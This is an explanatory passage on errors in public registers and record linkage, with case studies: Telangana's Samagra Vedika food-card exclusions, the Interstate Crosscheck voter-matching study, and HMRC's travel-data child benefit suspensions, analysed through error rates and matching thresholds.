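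Accuracy and completeness can differ because one move can cause two separate errors. If a tenant moves from Leeds to Bristol without updating her registration, her old entry makes the Leeds register less accurate, and her missing entry makes the Bristol register less complete. If she registers in Bristol but Leeds keeps her old entry, only accuracy is affected.

The accuracy figure also depends on how serious an error must be to count. In the Commission's 2018 study, 11% of entries had major errors, which gives the published accuracy of 89%. A further 9% had minor errors, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Millions missing from the electoral register in event of snap election*, so one entry in five was wrong in some way. A misspelt name may not stop anybody from voting, but it can prevent a match with the person's record in another register.

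Missing and outdated entries affect different people. Somebody missing from the electoral register cannot vote. An outdated entry usually does not harm the person who has left, but it can harm whoever lives at the address now. English councils give adults who live alone a discount on council tax, the local property tax, and compare their claims with the electoral register. A widow who claims the discount can come under suspicion because her former lodger is still registered at her address.

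### Earnings

Employers' wage reports are more recent than most land or address entries, but many people handle them. In the United States, employers report each worker's pay to SSA, which compares the name and Social Security number with the Numident. If they do not match, SSA puts the earnings in a holding file instead of crediting them to a worker. For tax years 2016 to 2020, employers and self-employed people reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over. SSA put these earnings in the holding file, mostly because the personal details did not match. One of the numbers appeared on 405 wage reports.

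These figures do not give an error rate for earnings, because the auditors looked only at the Social Security numbers of very old people. A mismatch could come from an employer's typing mistake, a worker using somebody else's number or a wrong birth date in the Numident. Whatever the cause, somebody probably earned the money, and an unmatched report can leave a gap in that worker's record and reduce their pension.

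Errors in earnings data affect benefits sooner in Britain. Employers report wages to the tax authority on or before each payday through a system called Real Time Information, and the DWP uses the reports to calculate many people's Universal Credit each month. An employer may report a payment late, enter the wrong National Insurance number or change a worker's payroll number so that one job appears as two. If the reported pay is too high, the worker will receive too little benefit that month.

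To measure the error rate of the reports, researchers would have to compare a random sample of them with payslips and bank statements. Counting claimants' complaints would miss many of these errors, because people have a reason to object when overstated pay loses them money but may not notice when understated pay gets them a larger payment. The DWP's estimates of overpayments do not measure the error rate, because an overpayment can have other causes, such as undeclared savings.

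Anyone measuring these errors would also have to choose whether to count reports or people. Suppose 0.5% of monthly reports are wrong. If the errors fall at random, a worker's chance of at least one wrong report in a year is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 5.8%. If the same few employers make all the errors and misreport the same workers every month, only 0.5% of workers are affected, but all their reports are wrong. Random errors therefore affect more than ten times as many people at the same rate per report.

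### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The main rates mean little without the details in the other columns.

| Register | Error rate | What counts as an error | Share of what | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Numident | 0.22% | A death that SSA later found to be wrong | Deaths posted in 2025 | SSA, from its own corrections |
| US Numident | 3.6% | No recorded death for a person born by 1920 | All numbers issued by March 2023 | Auditors, from a search of the database |
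| Dutch population register | 2.6% | A person not at the registered address, or with the wrong type of address | Registered people in autumn 2021 | CBS, from home visits |
| Dutch population register | 4.8% | Any difference between registered and actual residents | Addresses with registered residents in autumn 2021 | CBS, from home visits |
| Parliamentary register, Great Britain | 11% | An inaccurate entry | Entries in the 2022 register | Electoral Commission, from its own study |
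| Parliamentary register, Great Britain | 14% | An eligible person not registered at their current address | Eligible people in 2022 | Electoral Commission, from its own study |

The second column is a poor basis for ranking the registers because their errors were counted differently. It would make the British register look 50 times worse than SSA's record of deaths, but SSA counted errors that came to its attention, while the Dutch interviewers went looking for them. If CBS had counted only the addresses that residents had asked municipalities to correct, the Dutch rate would probably have been much lower.

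The rates also cover different periods. The Dutch figure describes one autumn, and more people will have had a wrong address at some point in the year. SSA's 0.22% covers the deaths it posted in a year, so about 1 in 450 new entries turned out to be wrong. This is the relevant rate for an agency deciding whether to trust a new death entry. A pensioner's risk of being wrongly recorded as dead is much smaller. SSA pays benefits to roughly 70 million people, and the 24,219 who had a false death record over five years amount to about 1 in 14,000 a year.

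The 3.6% rate counts deaths that SSA never recorded, so it does not measure either risk. The rate matters to an agency that keeps paying a pension until a death appears on the list. SSA officials told the auditors that they do not guarantee the accuracy of the Death Master File and that agencies using it should verify deaths themselves.

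## Linking records to the wrong person

Even if every entry in a register is correct, a family can lose its food aid when a program links an entry to the wrong person. The risk is greatest when registers share no identity number and the program must rely on names and addresses. The Indian state of Telangana used such a program to check food cards, and it wrongly matched a rickshaw puller with a man who owned a car.

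### How a program links records

Before linking records, the program cleans them by removing titles and punctuation, putting the parts of each name in a standard order and splitting addresses into house, street and district. This makes true matches easier to find, but it can also erase details that distinguish two people. For example, if a program drops middle names because clerks often leave them out, some cousins will look like the same person.

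The next task is to decide which records to compare. Telangana's government had more than 380 million individual records to work with, according to Amnesty International. Comparing each record with every other would mean about 72 quadrillion pairs, which would take 2,300 years at a million pairs a second. Programs therefore sort records into groups, for instance by postcode, and compare only those in the same group, a method engineers call blocking. If the transport office still lists a man's car under his old postcode, his records fall into different groups and the program never compares them. Designers reduce such missed links by grouping the records several times, for instance once by postcode and again by year of birth.

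The program then scores each remaining pair. It can compare two names by counting the letters that have to change to turn one into the other. "Selvam" and "Selvan" are one letter apart, which could mean one man with a misspelt name or two different men, so the score has to reflect how often each happens.

The Fellegi–Sunter model, which dates from 1969, does this with the ratio of *m* to *u*: how likely a result is for two records of one person, divided by how likely it is for records of two different people. Taking logarithms lets the program add up points for each field instead of multiplying the ratios:

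score = log₂(*m*₁/*u*₁) + log₂(*m*₂/*u*₂) + …

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. If a result is more common among pairs from different people than among true pairs, *m* is smaller than *u* and the points are negative. A blank field doesn't change the score.

In this example, Selvam, the son on Kamala's fictional food card, has never owned a van, but another man on his street has one. The probabilities here are invented.

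| Field | Food card | Vehicle register | *m* | *u* | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Selvam | Selvan | 8% | 1 in 400 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Father's name | Murugan | Murugan | 90% | 1 in 300 | 270 | 8.1 |
| Address | 12 Temple Street | 41 Temple Street | 16% | 1 in 100 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Year of birth | 1988 | blank | – | – | 1 | 0 |

The total is 17.1 points, which multiplies the odds that Selvam owns the van by about 138,000. The resulting probability depends on the starting odds. If the district has 50,000 vehicle owners and everyone on a food card owns one of the vehicles, the starting odds are 1 to 50,000 and the probability is 73%. If only one in 20 people on a food card owns one, the starting odds are about 1 to a million and the probability is 12%.

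The blank year of birth in the vehicle register also counts against him. If the register held a year that differed from his, his match score would drop by 3.3 points and the probability of a match would fall to 1.4%. The van's owner may well have been born in another year, but the program can't check.

Designers can estimate *u* by comparing randomly chosen pairs of records, since nearly all such pairs belong to different people. Estimating *m* is harder because it requires either pairs already known to match or a statistical method that infers the matches from the data.

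### Where to draw the line

A score becomes a link only when someone chooses a threshold. Suppose the district has 40,000 people on food cards, 2,000 of whom own a vehicle. These results are also invented and are consistent with the probabilities above.

| Threshold | Owners correctly linked | Owners missed | Other people wrongly linked | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 1,600 | 400 | 20 | 1% |
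| 20 points | 1,850 | 150 | 90 | 5% |
| 16 points | 1,950 | 50 | 590 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold from 24 to 20 finds 250 more owners and wrongly links 70 more people. Lowering it again to 16 finds only 100 more owners and adds 500 more false links, including Selvam's. The second reduction does worse because the clearest matches have already been made, and the remaining pairs are mostly records of different people with similar details.

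Fellegi and Sunter's method links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. Selvam's pair belongs in that middle band, and a clerk could settle it by asking when the van's owner was born. An agency that wants to save staff time has a reason to shrink the band, and if it removes the band entirely, every doubtful pair is linked or rejected without review.

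Finally, the program groups linked records into clusters, one for each person. If record A links to B and B links to C, the simplest method puts all three together, even if A and C have little in common. Suppose the electricity board has a customer called "Selvam, Temple Street" with no house number. That record could link to both the cardholder at number 12 and the van's owner at number 41, putting the two men in one cluster even though their records scored below the threshold when compared with each other. Stricter methods require all the records in a cluster to resemble one another, but they miss more true links.

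### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The private company Posidex Technologies built Samagra Vedika, Telangana's record linkage system, in 2016 so that the Hyderabad police could compile profiles of people of interest, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The state tried the system on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. It searches as many as 30 government databases for entries about the same person, including records of vehicles, houses, land, pensions, and water and electricity connections.

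The system appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, according to the state's presentation to the World Bank and Amnesty International's findings. Only names and addresses appear in every database, so for some searches the software has as little information to compare as in Selvam's case, or less.

Telangana gives food cards to families with incomes below 150,000 rupees a year in rural areas and 200,000 in towns. The family must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and nobody in it may have a regular job. If the software finds a record that matches a family member closely enough and shows that the family breaks any of these rules, it flags the family as ineligible. Each extra database or family member adds another chance of a false link. An official may overrule the flag but has to give reasons and evidence, while agreeing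 with it takes no further work.

In 2021, officials rejected Bismillah Bee's application for a food card on the ground that her family had a car. The car belonged to a man named Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband was Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller with mouth cancer who died that year. Officials had cancelled her previous card in 2016 and then taken more than four years to decide on the new application. Bee peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives.

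With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee got the car's registration number and traced the real owner. Officials agreed that the link was a mistake but then refused her again, saying that the family's income was over the limit. The Pulitzer Center investigation found that this was untrue.

Outsiders do not know how the software scored the two names. A letter-by-letter comparison would rate them as far apart, since turning "Syed Ali" into "Syed Hyder Ali" takes six insertions, counting the space, but a word-by-word comparison would rate them as close, because both parts of the shorter name appear in the longer one. A program that allows for missing middle names will find more true matches and also more false matches like this one. Syed and Ali are both common names among Hyderabad's Muslims, so a match on them should add little to the score. If the designers used one value of *u* for all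 names, it would add as much as a match on a rare name, and people with common names would be wrongly linked more often. Amnesty International had planned to test for this kind of bias in the audit it could not finish.

Maher Bee, who lives in a rented flat with her husband and five children, applied for a food card in 2018. Officials rejected her in 2021 for owning a four-wheeler, although her family has none and polio has left her husband unable to drive. A petition that reached the Supreme Court listed about ten wrongful exclusions. The reporters visited three of the families and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all three.

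### How accurate the state said it was

The state government has said that Samagra Vedika attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. This claim is hard to assess without knowing what the 5% is a share of. In the invented district, a threshold of 16 links 590 people to a vehicle that isn't theirs. They are 1.5% of the 40,000 people checked but 23% of those linked to a vehicle, and an official could truthfully report either figure as the error rate.

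Other official figures measure different things. The Reporters' Collective (2020) described a speech in which Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of the state's information technology, said he could produce a person's whole digital footprint from a name "at about 96% accuracy". He later told South First, in *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), that the algorithm filtered out spurious applications with up to 95% efficiency, compared with 84% before. If that means it catches up to 95% of ineligible applicants, the figure measures missed links but not false ones.

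The government has also said that the technology "never misses the right match" and produces the fewest false positives. With imperfect data, never missing the right match would require a low matching threshold, which would increase false positives.

### The Supreme Court's order and the re-check

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. At first the government said that everyone affected was a fraudulent claimant. S. Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court. The court dismissed his petition in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended, and he appealed.

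The Supreme Court of India's order of 27 April in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022) put the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million. The court directed the state to check in the field every card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. It also told the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, had been done before the cancellations. Chowdhury reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (2022) that the judges told the state it could not cancel cards before verifying them.

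The 1.9 million cancelled cards cannot all be attributed to Samagra Vedika, because the state began cancelling cards in 2014, two years before the system existed. According to The News Minute, the court heard that officials had considered 17 parameters, and Masood's lawyer blamed wrong entries of national identity numbers as well as the algorithm. Some of the cancellations were presumably correct, because the families had died out, moved away or become too well off to qualify.

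By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center investigation concluded that at least 7.5% of the cards had been wrongly rejected and that the true margin of error was much higher than the state's 5%. Neither conclusion follows from these figures, but the state did find that thousands of families who had lost their cards were eligible.

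The order covered all the cancelled cards, but these results cover only people who applied. Families who knew that the state had made a mistake had the strongest reason to apply, so the approval rate among them may be higher than it would be among all 1.9 million. Against that, some of the poorest families may never have heard about the re-check, or may have given up after years of refusals. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The range of possible totals is wide:

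| Assumption | Families found eligible | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only those already approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| Pending applications approved at the same rate | about 37,000 | 1.9% |
| All cancelled cards approved at the same rate | about 143,000 | 7.5% |

A family's circumstances could change between 2016 and 2022. A family that had sold its car by 2022 could win approval although the cancellation was correct, and one that had no car in 2016 but a salaried son by 2022 could fail although the cancellation was wrong. The same administration also judged its own earlier decisions, and Bee's experience suggests that proving a false link was not always enough.

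The results also don't give a reason for each approval. A card could have been restored because of a false link, an outdated vehicle entry, an identity number mistyped by a clerk or a change in the family's income. The 7.5% figure therefore cannot confirm or refute a claim that fewer than 5% of cases involve a false link. Inspectors could have measured how often false links occurred by visiting a random sample of households whose cards were cancelled and recording the cause of each error. If they had found that 7.5% of 1,000 sampled cards were wrongly cancelled, the margin of error would have been under two percentage points.

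The number of applicants is also in doubt. Masood told South First that, according to the chief secretary's submission to the Supreme Court, about a million people had reapplied, twice the July 2022 figure. The later figure may include applications that arrived after July or requests for new cards.

### The government's defence and what followed

Ranjan told the reporters that Samagra Vedika had replaced in-person checks that depended on officials' discretion and were "opaque and misused and led to corruption". He said that departments had tested the system on samples in various places and found very high accuracy, and that field checks had improved it further. He told South First that officials verify cases personally when the system overlooks a genuine beneficiary, and that Al Jazeera had found only one wrongly excluded applicant. The 15,471 approvals make it hard to believe that wrongful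 exclusions were so rare. The state could have strengthened his claim of high accuracy by publishing its sample tests. When a reporter asked how the system worked, officials showed her a fast slide presentation and did not let her record it or take a copy, according to The Reporters' Collective.

He had better grounds for worrying about ineligible claimants. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* examined the state's pensions for groups such as older people and widows. Of 2.74 million households with data from a state household survey, 435,112, or 16%, appeared ineligible for reasons such as having land, a four-wheeler, taxable income or another pension. The auditors relied on data analysis, so errors in the survey would affect their figure too. They also found that the survey table had no household details for 19% of beneficiaries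 and that the officers approving pensions could not see the original survey. Those officers had little means of checking what applicants told them, which a linkage system is supposed to provide.

In November 2023 the High Court found two of the women who had sued, including Maher Bee, eligible for food cards, but they had to wait until the state issued new cards. A different party took over the state government the following month and invited applications, but South First reported that it was screening them with the same software.

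Progress was slow at first. By 14 July 2025, when distribution of the new cards began, the state had received 2.83 million applications, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391, according to The Hans India's *New Ration Cards*. About 2.4 million had no decision. The state had just under 9 million cards in December 2023, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana*, and over 10.5 million cardholding families in July 2026, according to its *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* (2026). The increase includes newly formed households, so it does not show how many families regained a card they should never have lost.

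The state has also extended this kind of screening to housing. The local outlet Hyderabad News Hunt reports in *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification* that officials use AI-driven checks to find applicants for subsidised houses who already own a house, land or a luxury vehicle, and have cancelled thousands of applications. They have also stopped payments to people who had received earlier instalments. Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir are building similar family databases.

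### Counting false links among American voters

To measure how often a program links records to the wrong person, researchers need evidence that the program did not use. Such evidence was available for a study of American voter lists.

The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a consortium of states that compared their voter lists to find people registered in more than one state. It linked two registrations whenever the first name, last name and date of birth matched, and sent each state a list of its links. In 2012 it compared more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

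For *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues obtained the lists that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa before the 2012 and 2014 elections. For each pair of registrations, the lists showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched. Two strangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so a match almost always means that both registrations belong to one person, while a mismatch means they belong to two people unless a clerk mistyped a number.

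For 2012, both numbers were available in 34,900 pairs and disagreed in 8,913 (26%). For 2014, the share was 30%. About one in four of these links was therefore false, even though the name and full date of birth matched. In the other 65% of pairs, at least one number was missing, so officials could not easily have told correct links from false ones.

A large registry can contain many coincidental matches because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Suppose 300 voters have the same name and were born in the same year. They form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. About 123 pairs will match on name and date of birth even if nobody has registered twice.

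Names and birthdays are also related, so more people share both than if the two were independent. Women called June are disproportionately born in June, and many called Josefina are born on 19 March, their name day.

Goel and colleagues then looked up which of the registrations had been used to vote in 2012.

| Registrations used to vote | Same last four digits | Different last four digits |
|---|---|---|
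| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer one, or dates unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

In 1,483 pairs, both registrations were used to vote. All but seven of these pairs were two different voters, though an official looking only at names and birth dates might have suspected 1,483 people of voting twice.

The study's best-known result is that cancelling the older registration in each pair could block about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented. The ratio compares the 2,542 people who voted only under their older registration with the seven apparent double voters, which gives 363 to 1. The 2014 figures, 2,018 and nine, give 224 to 1. Crosscheck had linked these legitimate voters correctly, and the error was assuming that their older registration was out of date. A voter who moves away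 and later returns may use the original registration again, and some states record the date of the latest change while others keep the date of the first registration.

False links would have made the policy worse. Crosscheck recommended cancelling a registration only when the last four Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent, but Indiana's law told local officials to cancel an older Indiana registration when just the first name, last name and date of birth matched one elsewhere. That looser test also includes pairs with different digits. In 1,678 of those pairs only the holder of the older registration voted, and in 1,476 both people did, so cancelling the older registration could have blocked another 3,154 legitimate votes. Adding these to the 2,542 gives more than 800 potentially blocked legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

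These ratios come from one state's lists and from the minority of pairs with both numbers, so they may not hold elsewhere. Goel and colleagues point out that the conclusion would be the same even if double voting were five to ten times as common. At ten times the rate, the correctly linked voters alone would still outnumber the double votes by 36 to 1.

To estimate double voting across the whole country, the researchers counted the matching pairs of votes, subtracted the number they expected by chance and scaled up the remainder. This gave about 33,000 double votes in 2012, or one for every 4,000 voters. An earlier method, which ignored how names go in and out of fashion, would have given roughly ten times as many. The researchers did not try to decide which pairs came from the same person, because linkage models make more mistakes when few of the records truly match, and here fewer than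 1% did. A search for the few car owners among families on food aid has the same problem.

Even the estimate of 33,000 double votes is probably too high, because clerks sometimes credit a vote to the wrong registration. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina politician, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old entry instead of her own. Goel and colleagues checked poll books from 47 Philadelphia precincts against the electronic records and found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic records. If clerks everywhere made that mistake equally often, the estimate would fall to about 10,000, or one double vote for every 13,000 votes cast.

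## Records used to prove something they were not made to show

Crosscheck treated the older of an American voter's two registrations as proof that the voter had left for good. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, made a similar mistake with airline records in 2025. It suspended child benefit for 23,794 families because the records suggested that they had emigrated, but about 14,400 of them turned out to be eligible.

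HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026–27. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom, and entitlement usually runs out after eight weeks abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*. HMRC checks residency when a family first claims but may then have no contact with them until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of its spending on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad were among the most common causes.

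### What the travel records contain

In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, about using its travel records to find these families. The records come mainly from passenger details that airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators must send the government before a journey, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). They therefore include people who cancelled or missed their flight. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the border-control data on people arriving.

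HMRC had to make three assumptions to conclude from such a record that a family was no longer eligible: that they had boarded the plane, that a missing return record meant they had stayed abroad, and that they had not come back since. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residency.

One woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never took. The wedding she was going to had been cancelled. Another missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and a third turned back when her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail, a Belfast news site, reported these cases in *'Deeply troubling'*, part of the investigation with the Guardian that exposed the problem.

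Other people had travelled and come home. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother called Maria who flew to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin, where fares are often cheaper. The UK has no passport checks on the land border with Ireland, so the Home Office had no record of her return. Simon Pilbrow flew both ways through Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023. Two years later HMRC wrote to tell him it had no record of his return.

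HMRC believed Tina Pearson had moved to Spain, but she has no passport and has never been there. Either the record was false or it described somebody else's journey. Maria's outbound record, by contrast, was accurate and correctly linked to her, so a correction would not have helped.

### Three versions of the check

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 and began a first rollout in August 2025. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and began a second rollout in March 2026. These details come from the National Audit Office, except for the second rollout's results, which HMRC's chief executive sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026.

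| | Pilot | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back period | 12 months | Five years | HMRC proposes to lengthen it |
| Journeys covered | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Check against payroll records | Before the enquiry | After suspension | Before the enquiry |
| Suspension of payments | At the start | At the start | After a month without a reply |
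| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for travellers to the European Economic Area (EEA) | 15 or 18, depending on destination |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% of matches investigated | 38% of matches investigated | Almost half of about 650 closed cases |

The Digital Economy Act, which HMRC used to obtain the data, required the pilot. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and received 4,262 matches for people who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. It removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and removed 527 who appeared to have kept working in Britain.

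A payroll record does not prove residence. Someone can draw a British company pension while living in Spain, or work abroad for a firm that pays them through its British office. Staff therefore considered whether the claimant had gaps in pay, received a pension, worked for an international employer or was a company director. The check was still valuable because missing flight records do not affect payroll records.

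HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in Britain. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot prevented £15 million in incorrect payments.

The other 1,411 were eligible but lost their payments until HMRC accepted their evidence. HMRC had drawn the 200,000 at random, so it could have estimated from this rate that a national scheme covering 6.9 million families would wrongly suspend payments to about 49,000 of them. In its equality assessment, HMRC expected enquiries to include eligible people, but it put them at less than 1% of recipients and described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden". But 1% of recipients is 69,000 families, and HMRC understated what a sudden loss of income would mean for them.

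### What changed in the first rollout

HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of checking tax credits, another benefit. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the enquiry, when HMRC would already have stopped the payments. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the change.

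The workshop also approved a longer form, with 73 questions. Some people who move to an EEA country keep their right to British child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. But HMRC sent the form to everybody whose record showed a journey to an EEA country, including holidaymakers. It had not tested the form on claimants, and believes that most of those in the rollout received it. Claimants had a month to send bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary from their doctor and return tickets, which people who had never boarded the outbound flight did not have.

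The third change was unplanned. The Home Office's matching covered possible absences over five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period brought in Pilbrow's 2023 holiday and a five-day trip to New York that Eve Craven took about 18 months before HMRC wrote to her, as the BBC reported. Even a real absence in 2021 is weak evidence of where a family lives in 2025. Some matches concerned children born after the parent's supposed absence.

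It is unclear how much the longer period added to the total. A five-year search should produce more false matches, because each extra trip is another chance for a return to go unrecorded. But HMRC told the auditors that it had not noticed the change because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot.

Northern Ireland received most of the early attention, but it accounted for only about 5% of the eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants (90%) eligible, according to its letter of September 2026. Excluding Northern Ireland, about 60% of the suspensions were still wrong.

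HMRC emphasised to the auditors that its staff decided whether to suspend each payment, and that it did not use automated decision-making. This gave claimants little protection, because temporary staff were working from the travel match and had not yet checked the payroll records. In October and November HMRC trained them to do a simplified payroll check, and it automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, gave them four more weeks to reply, and backdated payments to those it found eligible.

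By the end of December it had settled 93% of the eligible cases, but it could not tell the auditors how long, on average, families had gone without money. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Why fewer of the flags were right

The confirmed rate is the share of flagged cases checked that turn out to be ineligible. The National Audit Office calculated it as 54% in the pilot (2,245 of 4,183) and 38% in the first rollout (9,010 of 23,794). Both figures count people cleared through payroll records as eligible, whether HMRC cleared them before or after suspending payments. Moving the payroll check to after suspension therefore does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, though it did increase the number of families who lost money.

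HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, and the auditors agree that these probably lowered the standard of proof. The simplified payroll check was also less strict, and it cleared 22% of matches, compared with 13% in the pilot. If this explanation is right, some of the people HMRC cleared were living abroad, and 38% is too low. Alternatively, the travel matches may have been worse because of the five-year search. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but HMRC could find out by fully checking the evidence for a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

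The 38% figure may also be too high. HMRC ends the benefit when a claimant does not reply, so its count of ineligible people includes some who never sent any evidence. The count rose from 1,000 at the end of December 2025 to 9,600 at the end of February 2026, as deadlines passed and staff completed the remaining cases. A parent who has emigrated may never see a letter sent to their old British address, but neither may a parent who has moved house within Britain, and others may mistake the letter for a scam. Pearson ignored hers for that reason until her money stopped. HMRC therefore also used silence as evidence of where people lived, and its figures do not show how many cases depended on it.

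Appeals in the pilot suggest how often such decisions are wrong. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that about 14% of the pilot's refusals were overturned on appeal. This agrees with the auditors' later count of 2,245 people removed from the benefit, which is 14% lower than the 2,600 in early reports, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. In the first rollout, the count of ineligible people had fallen by only about 3%, from 9,600 to 9,300, by July 2026.

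### Why the published counts differ

The number of families whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended has been reported as 3,673, almost 15,000, about 17,000, 13,700, "over 8000" and 14,400. All six figures refer to the same 23,794 suspensions. The table lists the main counts alongside the corrected series HMRC published in September 2026.

| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Ineligible, as first published | Eligible, as later corrected |
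|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | – | 2,500 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 (4.3%) | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | About 17,000 (71%) | – | 12,800 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 13,700 |
| April 2026, audit office | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 14,100 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 14,400 |

Some of the variation comes from cases HMRC had not yet decided. It could clear an eligible employee quickly through payroll records, but it had to wait for replies before ending a claim. The early counts therefore included most of the eligible families but few ineligible ones. By 30 November HMRC had found only 4.3% of claimants to be fraudulent, according to The Detail, but 7,781 cases were still open.

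HMRC had also wrongly counted people whom it had assessed without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to the Treasury Committee. The corrected figures for November and December each have about 4,200 fewer eligible families than the originals. The corrected November table also has about 4,200 more open cases, so almost all of that month's difference comes from families whom HMRC had prematurely counted as cleared.

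The figure of "almost 15,000" was therefore much too high for November 2025, but the final count came close to it. The error explains why the total appeared to fall from about 17,000, reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, to 13,700 in March. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), which invited evidence by 3 July 2026, still gave the January position that HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70% of cases.

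The auditors' eligible share of 59% matches HMRC's April figure, but their ineligible share is 38%, compared with HMRC's 40%. The gap arises because the auditors counted cases as undecided if the claimant had asked HMRC to reconsider its decision. This removed 507 of HMRC's roughly 9,500 ineligible cases in April, leaving 9,010. By July the eligible share had risen to 61%, as some claimants won their reconsiderations.

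The lowest recent figure leaves out some of the families affected. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives the number of eligible claimants who lost payments without warning as "over 8000". This seems to count the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry but not the 5,327 whom it cleared through payroll records, although HMRC had suspended payments to both groups. The best estimate is therefore 14,400, which could rise slightly if more people win their reconsiderations.

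### The second rollout

HMRC now sends a letter first and suspends payments only if the claimant does not reply within a month. The claimant then has another month before HMRC ends the claim. The new forms are shorter, and claimants must provide two items of evidence, return tickets and bank statements, instead of four. They can submit these online. Claimants who were away for less than eight weeks can declare this on the form. Claimants who may be covered by the withdrawal agreement still receive the long questionnaire, but only after their first reply.

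HMRC also removes cases before writing to anybody, including those involving people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, parents who had opted out of payments because of their income, and children born after the absence. It opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, and a separate team checked every case.

HMRC's letter compares the second rollout's confirmed rate, almost half, with 39% in the first. This makes the new process look better than it is, because the 39% includes the 5,327 families cleared through payroll records, and HMRC now removes such families before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's confirmed rate is about 51%, so the rate among families who receive a letter has not improved so far. It may rise, because HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 cases by 27 July, and in the first rollout ineligible cases took longer to close.

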